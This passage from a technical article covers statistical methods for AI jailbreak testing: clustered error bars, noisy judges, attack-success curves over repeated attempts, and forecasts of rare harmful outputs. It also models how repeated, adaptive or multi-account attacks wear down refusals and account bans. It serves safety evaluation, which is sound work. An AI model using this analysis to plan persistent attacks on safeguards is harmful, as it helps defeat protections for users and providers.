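With 60 requests and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 120, however many times each request is repeated. A tester with a fixed number of trials should therefore use as many different requests as possible and repeat requests only when there are no new ones left. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeating helps when the requests' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per request cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one, six cut it by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

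Dependence between trials of the same request is easy to spot in the raw results. If 60 requests were each run five times and half of the 300 trials failed, only about 4 requests would give the same result all five times if the trials were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between trials of the same request, about 30 would (if the requests' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution).

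Different requests can be dependent too. Miller analysed a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.62 percentage points, but the ordinary formula gave 0.86. For a reading test with many questions on each passage, the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one. A jailbreak test that rewords or translates a few base requests has the same structure, so the tester should treat all versions of a base request as one cluster.

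The usual remedy is to resample whole requests. The tester draws 60 requests at random from the original 60, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn request keeps all its trials, at every attack strength. The tester fits a curve to the new data set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates. If each stripe has its own requests, the tester draws separately within each stripe. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes this procedure for accuracy scores and notes that resampling single answers would understate the uncertainty.

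Suppose the four stripes in the worked example had each contained 12 requests run five times, instead of 60 different requests. With ρ = 0.5 at every level, the standard errors would grow by a factor of √3. The interval for θ would widen to 6.8–12.1 turns, and the interval for β would widen from 0.63–1.01 to 0.48–1.16. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) points out that people increasingly use test results to decide whether a model meets a required standard. If the standard were a median capacity of at least 7 turns, this model would pass based on the original interval, but the result would be inconclusive with the wider one because it extends below 7.

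Resampling becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small benchmarks, also found that clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow in small samples. It recommends Bayesian models in which each cluster has its own failure probability, drawn from a shared distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits such a model using a mixture of Beta distributions, and its estimates from 5 trials per task closely follow a reference based on 80.

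Differences between requests add uncertainty only when the tester wants to generalize beyond the requests tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all questions of that kind. For the 300 trials above, the standard error is 2.0 points for the failure rate on those 60 requests and 5.0 points for the failure rate on similar requests in general. The ordinary formula gives 2.9 points, which is wrong for both. A fragility curve normally describes requests in general, so the larger figure applies.

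### Attacks that succeed only some of the time

Randomness also enters when an attack searches for a prompt and when a judge scores the response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied both with four automated attacks, five open-weight models and two judges. They scored each jailbreak prompt up to ten times and counted it as a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. For one attack that uses another model to refine its prompts, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

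The judge's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, accounted for the whole decline. At temperature 0 the judge never changed its mind, and ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. For a multi-turn attack under the ten-verdict rule, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ASR from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction describes this effect as an inflation of single-verdict rates, but the results show a fall.)

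Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict rates are too high. Their data show that the verdicts are noisy, but not whether a single verdict or a unanimous rule is more accurate. A judge that flags a harmful response 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so requiring ten unanimous verdicts would miss most real failures. Testers can either set the judge's temperature to 0 or average several verdicts, then correct for the judge's error rates as described earlier.

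An attack that searches for prompts usually keeps a prompt after one success, which may have been luck. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded ten times in a row, the ASR under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 points. A test that reuses stored prompts should therefore measure them only on new responses, excluding the successes that got them stored.

Repeating the whole attack with a new random seed moved most results by up to 20 points, and one by 50. These swings were partly due to the small test set, since one changed outcome among ten prompts shifts the result by 10 points. The study's confidence intervals are calculated as if every combination of prompt and seed were independent. With ten prompts, five seeds and an ASR of 50%, the margin is about 13 points either way, but a correlation of 0.5 between seeds on the same prompt would widen it to about 22.

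Responses to plain requests also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts without any attack to four small open-weight models, using four temperatures and five seeds. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial help or compliance) was not the same in every run. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of labels changed with the seed, partly because of tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and partly because of the judge.

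Running more trials doesn't correct for differences in how testers configure an attack. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after they changed the number of responses allowed and the number of parallel searches. They don't claim statistical significance, but on 50 requests a 32-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. For a fragility curve, the tester should keep these settings the same at every intensity, publish them, and run each attack from the start with at least three seeds, the minimum that Monteuuis and colleagues advise.

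### Curves that do not run from 0 to 1

Some failure rates start above zero or level off below one, which a lognormal curve cannot do. Adding two plateaus to the formula allows for both:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ( ln(x/θ) / β )

The lower plateau is γ (gamma) and the upper one is 1 − λ (lambda). θ is the intensity at which the failure rate is halfway between the plateaus, which need not be 50%. If the upper plateau is below 50%, the model has no median capacity because its failure rate never reaches 50%.

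Leaving real plateaus out of the fitted model distorts the whole curve. Suppose a model's true failure rate rises from 5% to 80%, with θ = 8 turns and β = 0.5. The table shows the result if a tester measures these rates exactly at five lengths, from 2 to 32 turns, and fits an ordinary lognormal curve by maximum likelihood.

| Turns | True failure rate | Ordinary lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not tested) | 5% | 1% |
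| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% |
| 8 | 43% | 39% |
| 16 | 74% | 65% |
| 32 | 80% | 86% |
| 64 (not tested) | 80% | 96% |

The fitted dispersion is 1.02, twice the true value, because the curve has to spread out to fit both plateaus. The errors are largest outside the tested range, where there are no data to check the formula against. A chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps between observed and predicted failures, each divided by its variance. It would detect this misfit only about half the time with 60 trials at each length, but almost always with 240.

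Perception researchers have long used such plateaus because people and animals sometimes respond to nothing or miss an obvious signal. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* sets the lower plateau to the response rate in trials without a stimulus. AI testers can do the same by sending every request once with no attack. The upper plateau is harder to estimate. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* fits λ between 0 and 0.1, which reduces the bias from a few stray misses. But *Categorical phoneme labeling in children with dyslexia* notes that expectations about the plateaus that are too broad or too narrow can bias the slope.

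Extra parameters always improve the fit, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* keeps the plateaus only when a model comparison justifies them. One such comparison, the Akaike information criterion, requires each added parameter to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. The study also cautions that errors on the easiest stimuli do not prove a plateau, since the curve may still be rising. Similarly, a failure rate of 80% at the strongest attack tested could be a ceiling, or stronger attacks could raise it further. Nearly equal rates at two or more attack levels are much better evidence of a ceiling.

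### Curves without a formula

Adding plateaus to the curve doesn't help if the failure rate jumps at a threshold. Monotone regression assumes only that the rate never falls as intensity rises. Wherever an observed rate is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their pooled average. If a model fails in 9 of 60 trials at one level and 7 of 60 at the next, both levels get 16/120, or 13%. The result is the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed data most likely, and it can have steps and plateaus anywhere.

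Monotone regression would also hide a real fall in the failure rate. If failures went from 24 of 60 to 12 of 60 under stronger pressure, it would report 30% at both levels. The 20-point drop is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the rate falls. Testers should compare the raw rates before fitting a curve that cannot fall.

A kernel method does not assume a direction. It estimates the failure rate at intensity x as a weighted average of the outcomes yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

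P(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp( −(ln x − ln xᵢ)² / 2h² )

Trials close to x get the most weight. A trial one bandwidth h away counts 61% as much as a trial at x itself, and a trial two bandwidths away counts 14% as much. A small h gives a ragged curve, and a large h flattens real features. The method suits measures such as compute, where every trial can have its own intensity. With four stripes, there are no trials at intensities between the stripes to average.

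In *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, Mai, Konakli and Sudret used such methods to check the lognormal form. They simulated a three-storey steel frame under 20,000 artificial earthquakes and estimated its curves both with kernels and by sorting the earthquakes into narrow bins of intensity. The two methods gave almost identical curves, so these served as the reference. The table shows how far the lognormal medians were from the kernel medians at three levels of sideways movement (drift).

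| Drift threshold | Peak acceleration, maximum likelihood | Peak acceleration, regression | Spectral acceleration, maximum likelihood | Spectral acceleration, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | −3% | +3% | +9% | −2% |
| 1.5% | +2% | −19% | +8% | −4% |
| 2.5% | −3% | −15% | −7% | +8% |

The regression method fits a straight line to the logarithm of drift against the logarithm of intensity. It assumes the scatter around that line is the same at every intensity, which was false for this frame. When intensity was measured by peak acceleration, the method put the median up to 19% too low and so overstated the chance of failure. When it was measured by spectral acceleration, the maximum-likelihood medians were no more accurate overall than the regression medians, but Mai and colleagues judged the full maximum-likelihood curves more accurate at the two higher thresholds. They recommend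 maximum likelihood for anyone who wants a lognormal curve, and a non-parametric method when the details matter, because the lognormal curve smooths some of them out.

The same team, Sudret, Mai and Konakli, had been harsher in a 2014 preprint, *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations*, where they concluded that lognormal curves differ significantly from non-parametric ones. Neither paper supports trusting the lognormal formula without checking it, and AI testers have less reason to trust it than engineers do. Testers can draw a monotone or kernel estimate over the fitted curve without running extra trials. Kernel estimates also worked with far fewer data in the 2017 study, which applied them to a bridge column under 531 recorded earthquakes.

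If several shapes look plausible, the tester needs a rule for choosing. Lallemant, Kiremidjian and Burton (2015), in *Statistical procedures for developing earthquake damage fragility curves*, compare models by their prediction error under a user-defined loss function. AI testers can do this with held-out trials, as they do when comparing intensity scales, but they should hold back whole requests. Squared error, like a least-squares fit, gives too little weight to mistakes about rare failures. Under a loss based on the logarithm of the predicted probability, predicting 1% when the true rate is 5% adds about 13 times as much expected loss as predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%.

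### Sparse results at the low end

Under weak attacks, a safe model may not fail at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 trials the bound is 4.9%, so seeing no failures is compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 20. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The ordinary standard error is useless here, because it is zero when the observed rate is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for independent trials. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 failures in 60 trials is 0% to 6.0%.

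Repeated trials make the bound harder to calculate. If 60 requests are run five times each with no failures, every outcome is the same, so the data can't be used to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count each request once and keep the bound at 5%, instead of claiming 1% from 300 trials.

A fitted curve gives a much smaller figure for weak attacks, but that figure depends mostly on the formula chosen. The table compares the lognormal curve from the worked example with two other common shapes, both chosen to match it at 4 and 16 turns. The log-logistic curve is 1/(1 + (9.1/x)²), and the Weibull curve is 1 − exp(−(x/12.8)^1.51).

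| Turns | Observed | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 0.35% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 8 | 45% | 44% | 44% | 39% |
| 16 | 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |

A chi-squared test on the 240 conversations would reject none of the three curve shapes, yet their estimates at one turn differ by a factor of six. The lognormal fit's confidence interval doesn't reflect this disagreement because it is calculated assuming that the lognormal shape is right. At one turn, the interval runs from 0.05% to 1.8%, which excludes the Weibull estimate.

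The gap grows quickly on scales that extend further below the median, such as money or compute. At one hundredth of the median capacity, the lognormal curve gives a probability of failure of about 1 in 100 million, and the log-logistic curve gives 1 in 10,000. If either figure is multiplied by millions of weak attempts, the expected number of failures depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

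To tell these shapes apart, the tester has to run more trials at the low end of the curve, where 500 one-turn conversations would produce about 2 failures under the lognormal curve, 6 under the log-logistic and 10 under the Weibull. More trials in the middle would help little. If the low-end trials are too expensive, the report should give the range across all the shapes that fit and mark the lowest intensity tested.

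### Unlike requests in one curve

A curve that pools several kinds of harm is flatter than the curves for each kind. If the categories have the same dispersion but different median capacities, the pooled dispersion is roughly

β_pooled² = β² + variance of ln θ between categories

Suppose half the requests belong to a category with a median capacity of 4 turns and half to a category with a median of 20, each with a dispersion of 0.4. The pooled dispersion is 0.90. At 4 turns the pooled failure rate is 25%, although the first category fails half the time and the second almost never fails. A flat stretch in the middle of the curve is a typical sign of such a mixture.

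An overall average can hide a small category in which a model often fails. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with 5.9% of requests overall but with 45.9% of copyright requests, which made up 112 of the 876. If both figures come from the same responses, copyright accounts for nearly all of the compliance, since 45.9% of 112 is 51 and 5.9% of 876 is 52. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, and it is debatable whether reproducing copyrighted text belongs with the other harms. Either way, the overall rate is too low for copyright requests and too high for the rest.

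Drawing a separate curve for every category soon leaves too few trials for each one. Larsen's self-harm category had only 15 prompts, and 15 independent trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate. Searching many categories for a weak one also produces false alarms. With 12 categories and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests is a simple correction. Such corrections can change conclusions. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, applied one to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

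Mixed models are a compromise between one curve and many. They give each category and each request its own shift, but assume that the shifts come from a common bell curve, so small categories borrow information from the rest:

Φ⁻¹(P) = a + (category shift) + (request shift) + b ln x

Keller and colleagues apply models of this family to AI benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions on one task and more between attempts at the same question on the other. Two safety tests with equal failure rates could differ in the same way, and a tester would need more requests for one and more repeats of each request for the other.

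The dispersion needs care when a tester reads it from a mixed model. The slope b describes a single request, whose curve is steeper than the average over all requests. If the request shifts have a standard deviation of s, then

β for all requests = √(1 + s²) / b

With s = 1 and b = 1.72, the dispersion is 0.58 for a single request and 0.82 for the population of requests. A tester who published 0.58 as the model's dispersion would understate failures under weak attacks. At a quarter of the median capacity, the curve for a single typical request gives a failure probability of 0.8%, while the average over all requests is 4.5%.

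## Curves over repeated attempts and how far they can be extended

The most common curve in AI safety testing plots ASR@N against the number of attempts, N. Testers often stop at around a hundred attempts per request, but an attacker with a simple script can make many thousands. Testers therefore have to predict the part of the curve that matters most for such an attacker.

### One request and many requests

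If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

The average over many requests rises more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and further increases depend on the hard ones. Suppose p is 10% for half the requests and 0.1% for the other half, an average of about 5%. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded but only about 10% of the hard ones, so ASR@100 is 55%. If every request had p = 5%, ASR@100 would be 99%. A tester who knows only the average success rate of a single attempt will therefore predict too steep a rise.

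### Exposure and strength

The horizontal axis of an ordinary fragility curve shows the strength of the load, while a curve over attempts shows the number of loads of the same strength. The closest engineering equivalent is the chance that a building collapses in at least one of N equally strong earthquakes, with full repairs after each. That chance approaches one as N grows, even for a sturdy building, so a rising ASR@N curve is not evidence that the model weakens under pressure. To study the effects of both attack strength and repetition, a tester can estimate each request's p at every attack strength and then calculate ASR@N for each strength.

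Repetition also limits how steep the curve can be. If every request has the same small p, the number of attempts before the first success still varies by chance, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of π/√6, or about 1.28. Differences between requests add to this:

β ≈ √( 1.64 + variance of ln p )

When successes are rare, a curve over independent attempts can't have a dispersion as low as 0.4, the value for the building in the earlier examples. The random-variation attack on Llama-3.1-8B had a dispersion of about 1.6. If its attempts were independent, chance alone would account for almost two thirds of the variance. A large β on this axis therefore gives less information about the model than a large β on an axis of attack strength.

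### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, offers a method called SABER for extending the curve. It assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/(a + b). Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution gives an exact formula:

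1 − ASR@N = Γ(a+b) Γ(b+N) / [ Γ(b) Γ(a+b+N) ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the formula simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a)

The parameter a describes how common very hard requests are. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−a), so the attacker progresses slowly when a is small. The table uses a = 0.4 and b = 4, values from the paper's simulations.

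| Attempts | Exact Beta model | Large-N formula | Every request at p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | not valid | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 96% | 100% |

In this population, 30% of requests have a success probability below 1%, and 12% have a probability below 0.1%. These requests keep the curve from reaching 100%.

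To estimate a and b, the tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. The version of SABER that did best in most tests then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only a to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a

In the example, 26% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 0.1^0.4, or 0.40, leaves about 11% unbroken after 1,000.

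Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true curve, then predicted ASR@1000 from a random 100 of those attempts. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract and the average of the 12 errors in its results table. The introduction incorrectly gives 1.25.

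The simple alternative, which plugs each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, had an average error of 12.04 points. It fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed. A request with p = 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000.

SABER's errors were small, but nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the dangerous direction, and only two were too high. The largest error, 6 points, came from a combination where the Beta distribution fitted the counts poorly. Two other combinations failed the paper's test of fit more clearly, yet their predictions were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The predictions extended the curve only tenfold, so the results support predictions for 1,000 attempts much better than predictions for a million.

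The paper's confidence interval for these predictions accounts for uncertainty in *a* but treats the measured ASR@n as exact. This makes the interval too narrow for a tester who wants to generalize to other requests of the same kind. With 159 requests and an ASR@100 of 74%, the standard error of the measured ASR@100 is 3.5 points for that purpose.

An attack's growth rate can matter more than its success rate on the first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions give a single-attempt success rate of about 27% for a model trained to write adversarial text and about 15% for an attack that randomly changes letters. By 15 attempts the letter-changing attack had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75%. Its growth rate, a, was 0.37, more than twice the trained model's 0.16.

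SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate τ:

N = n · [ (1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ) ]^(1/a)

If ASR@100 is 74%, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts with a = 0.4 but only 800 with a = 0.8. The paper's remark that a small value of a makes risk grow rapidly contradicts this formula. In three tests based on 200 attempts per request, the method predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and it actually took 484, 320 and 223. The third test barely goes beyond the measured range, so it is a weak test of extrapolation.

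Estimating a requires repeating each request, but not many times. In simulations with a = 0.4, b = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of a was most precise with about 1,000 requests and 10 attempts at each.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

The law N^(−a) is polynomial, and Halder and colleagues worked out when growth is faster. Let s be a request's probability of getting a safe response on one attempt, and let s_max be the highest value of s among the requests. They assume that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of s_max is proportional to ε^ν (ν is the Greek letter nu). For large N,

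1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN), where μ = −ln s_max

and C is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, s_max is 1 and μ (mu) is 0, so the exponential factor disappears. SABER's law is this case, with ν = a. If even the safest request succeeds 1% of the time, μ is about 0.01. The exponential factor then cuts the share of unbroken requests to 37% of its polynomial value after 100 attempts, and to 0.004% of it after 1,000.

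In their experiments, growth under attack stayed close to polynomial for a strong model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, and became much faster for the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. A weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one makes every request at least slightly vulnerable.

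*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. A polynomial with a fixed exponent requires many requests with extremely small success probabilities. If the logarithm of the success probability is instead normally distributed across requests, such requests are rarer, and the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts. Biroli attacked open-weight models by adding random noise to their internal representation of up to 400 harmful requests. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

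The spread of ln p matters as much as its average. Biroli tuned the noise for each model so that the average success rate was between 1% and 5%. The fitted values give a success rate of about 5% on the first attempt for both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but after 100 attempts they give about 97% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. The standard deviation of ln p is 0.55 for the smaller model and 1.76 for the larger, so the larger has many more requests that are very hard to break. The formula above gives dispersions over attempts of about 1.4 for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger.

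Biroli's model also extrapolated better than SABER's Beta model. After a fit to 100 noisy versions of each request, its predictions for up to 10,000 versions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 in the share of unbroken requests. The Beta model was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models. However, the fit for Biroli's model used 300 responses to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, three times the 10,000 attempts it predicted. The fit is useful evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not reduce the sampling needed for a long test.

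Biroli argues that exponential growth can come from the test set alone. Any finite test set has a hardest request. Once the other requests have almost certainly been broken, the share still unbroken depends on that request and shrinks exponentially. When Biroli redrew the curve for random subsets of the requests, larger subsets followed the slower law for longer, as this explanation predicts.

The point of departure also depends on the judge. For the smaller Qwen model, it came at about 100 attempts with a lenient judge and at an estimated 20,000 with a stricter one, based on the fitted law. In a human check, only 14% of the responses flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, so the curves based on that judge describe what it flags more than what people would call a failure.

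The two explanations are compatible, because a finite test set always has an s_max below 1 unless one of its requests is completely immune. The exponential fall is real for the same list of requests, and a tester can use it. But the tester cannot safely assume that the hardest new request of the same kind will be as easy to break as the hardest one on the list.

### Repeating a request without an attack

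An attacker may not need a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models 10,000 times each. They compared the results with a single response generated by always picking the most likely next token.

| Model | Harmful in the single response | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
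|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the single-response test but differ by 10 percentage points after 10,000 responses. Judge errors could inflate the last column, since a judge that wrongly flags an average of one response in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as broken through false alarms alone. The judge marked only 17.9% of requests as broken for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its responses.

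Ten thousand responses per request is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and corrected for the difference:

p ≈ (1/k) Σ hᵢ · P_target(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge finds response xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. P_target and P_unsafe are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models assign to that response. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

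The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that probability, 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model usually don't have. In the study, innocent rewordings of a request could also change p by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for other wordings.

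*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrowed the idea of repetition from electronics, where engineers stress components to make them fail sooner. Broadwater sent 90 safety-related prompts to four models. At temperature 0, the models first answered each prompt three times, as in a typical benchmark, and then 100 times.

For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test, as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ predicts for any prompt that fails occasionally. The average failure rate per response has the same expected value after three responses as after 100, but it is less noisy after 100. Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

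The definition of failure had a large effect on the comparison between two of the models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful responses and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma fails between 2.5 and 11 times as often, depending on the definition. Temperature was meant to act as a stress, but raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's overall failure rate from about 8% to 3%, so temperature is not a reliable measure of stress intensity for every model.

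### Forecasting failures on requests nobody has tested

A deployed model receives new requests as well as repeated ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting the riskiest requests from a small test set. The method estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. These estimates are informative even when no response in the test fails, because they still distinguish a request with a probability of 1% from one with a probability of 0.0001%.

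They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = c + dψ

They fit the line, with intercept c and slope d, to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer requests. Suppose one request in 100 has p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has p of at least 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Along a straight line, −ln p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The line therefore predicts a p of about 0.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

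Most of the tests used requests for instructions on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

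They compared the line with a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The line's forecasts of how often a request's p would exceed a high threshold were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. A formula that describes typical requests well can therefore be very inaccurate for rare ones.

These forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. The new requests came from the same source as the old ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. In a smaller test closer to real use, the team sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key terms. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would have a p above 50%.

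Forecasting was harder with real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

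They identify two causes that depend on the model: the true curve may bend away from the straight line, or the test set may lack a rare and risky kind of request. If one request in 1,000 is of this kind, a set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, and no method of fitting a curve to that set can reveal the gap. A set of 2,050 has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the models' worst failures would follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial test settings. A developer could do this before release, but it doesn't help an outside tester who has to evaluate the model as it is.

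### What breaks an extrapolation

Some requests may never succeed, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. SABER's basic model has no place for them, since under a Beta distribution every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues give an extension in which a share π of requests is immune:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · ( 1 − [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a) )

The curve then levels off at 1 − π. The saturating curve that Wang and colleagues fitted against compute has a similar ceiling. But a short test can barely distinguish an immune request from a very hard one. The table compares the earlier example with a population in which 15% of requests are immune and the rest follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.68 and b = 5.7.

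| Attempts | No immune requests | 15% immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 43% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 84% |

159 requests are too few to reliably tell these curves apart within the first 100 attempts. With stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests survived even 10,000 attempts, which shows only that p is below about 0.03% for each. Biroli's fit keeps such requests as censored trials.

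Account bans stop a sequence of attempts early. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider closes the account after a failed attempt with probability c. The chance of success before a ban is

p / [ p + (1 − p)c ]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (c), an attacker with one account has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, although at least one of 1,000 uninterrupted attempts would almost certainly succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84% if the provider doesn't link them. Bans therefore affect how many accounts an attack takes more than whether it eventually succeeds, so the number of accounts is a better horizontal axis than the number of attempts.

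Attackers who learn from each refusal violate the assumption that p stays the same. Biroli notes that the model doesn't describe attacks that refine their prompts step by step. If p starts at 1% and grows by 5% of its value with each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 12% after ten attempts, compared with 10% for an attacker who doesn't learn. After 50 attempts, the figures are 88% and 39%. A tester who fitted a curve to the first ten attempts would probably miss the difference and so badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who makes many more.

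Defenses can also change during a long test or attack. If an update lowers p from 1% to 0.1% after the first 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

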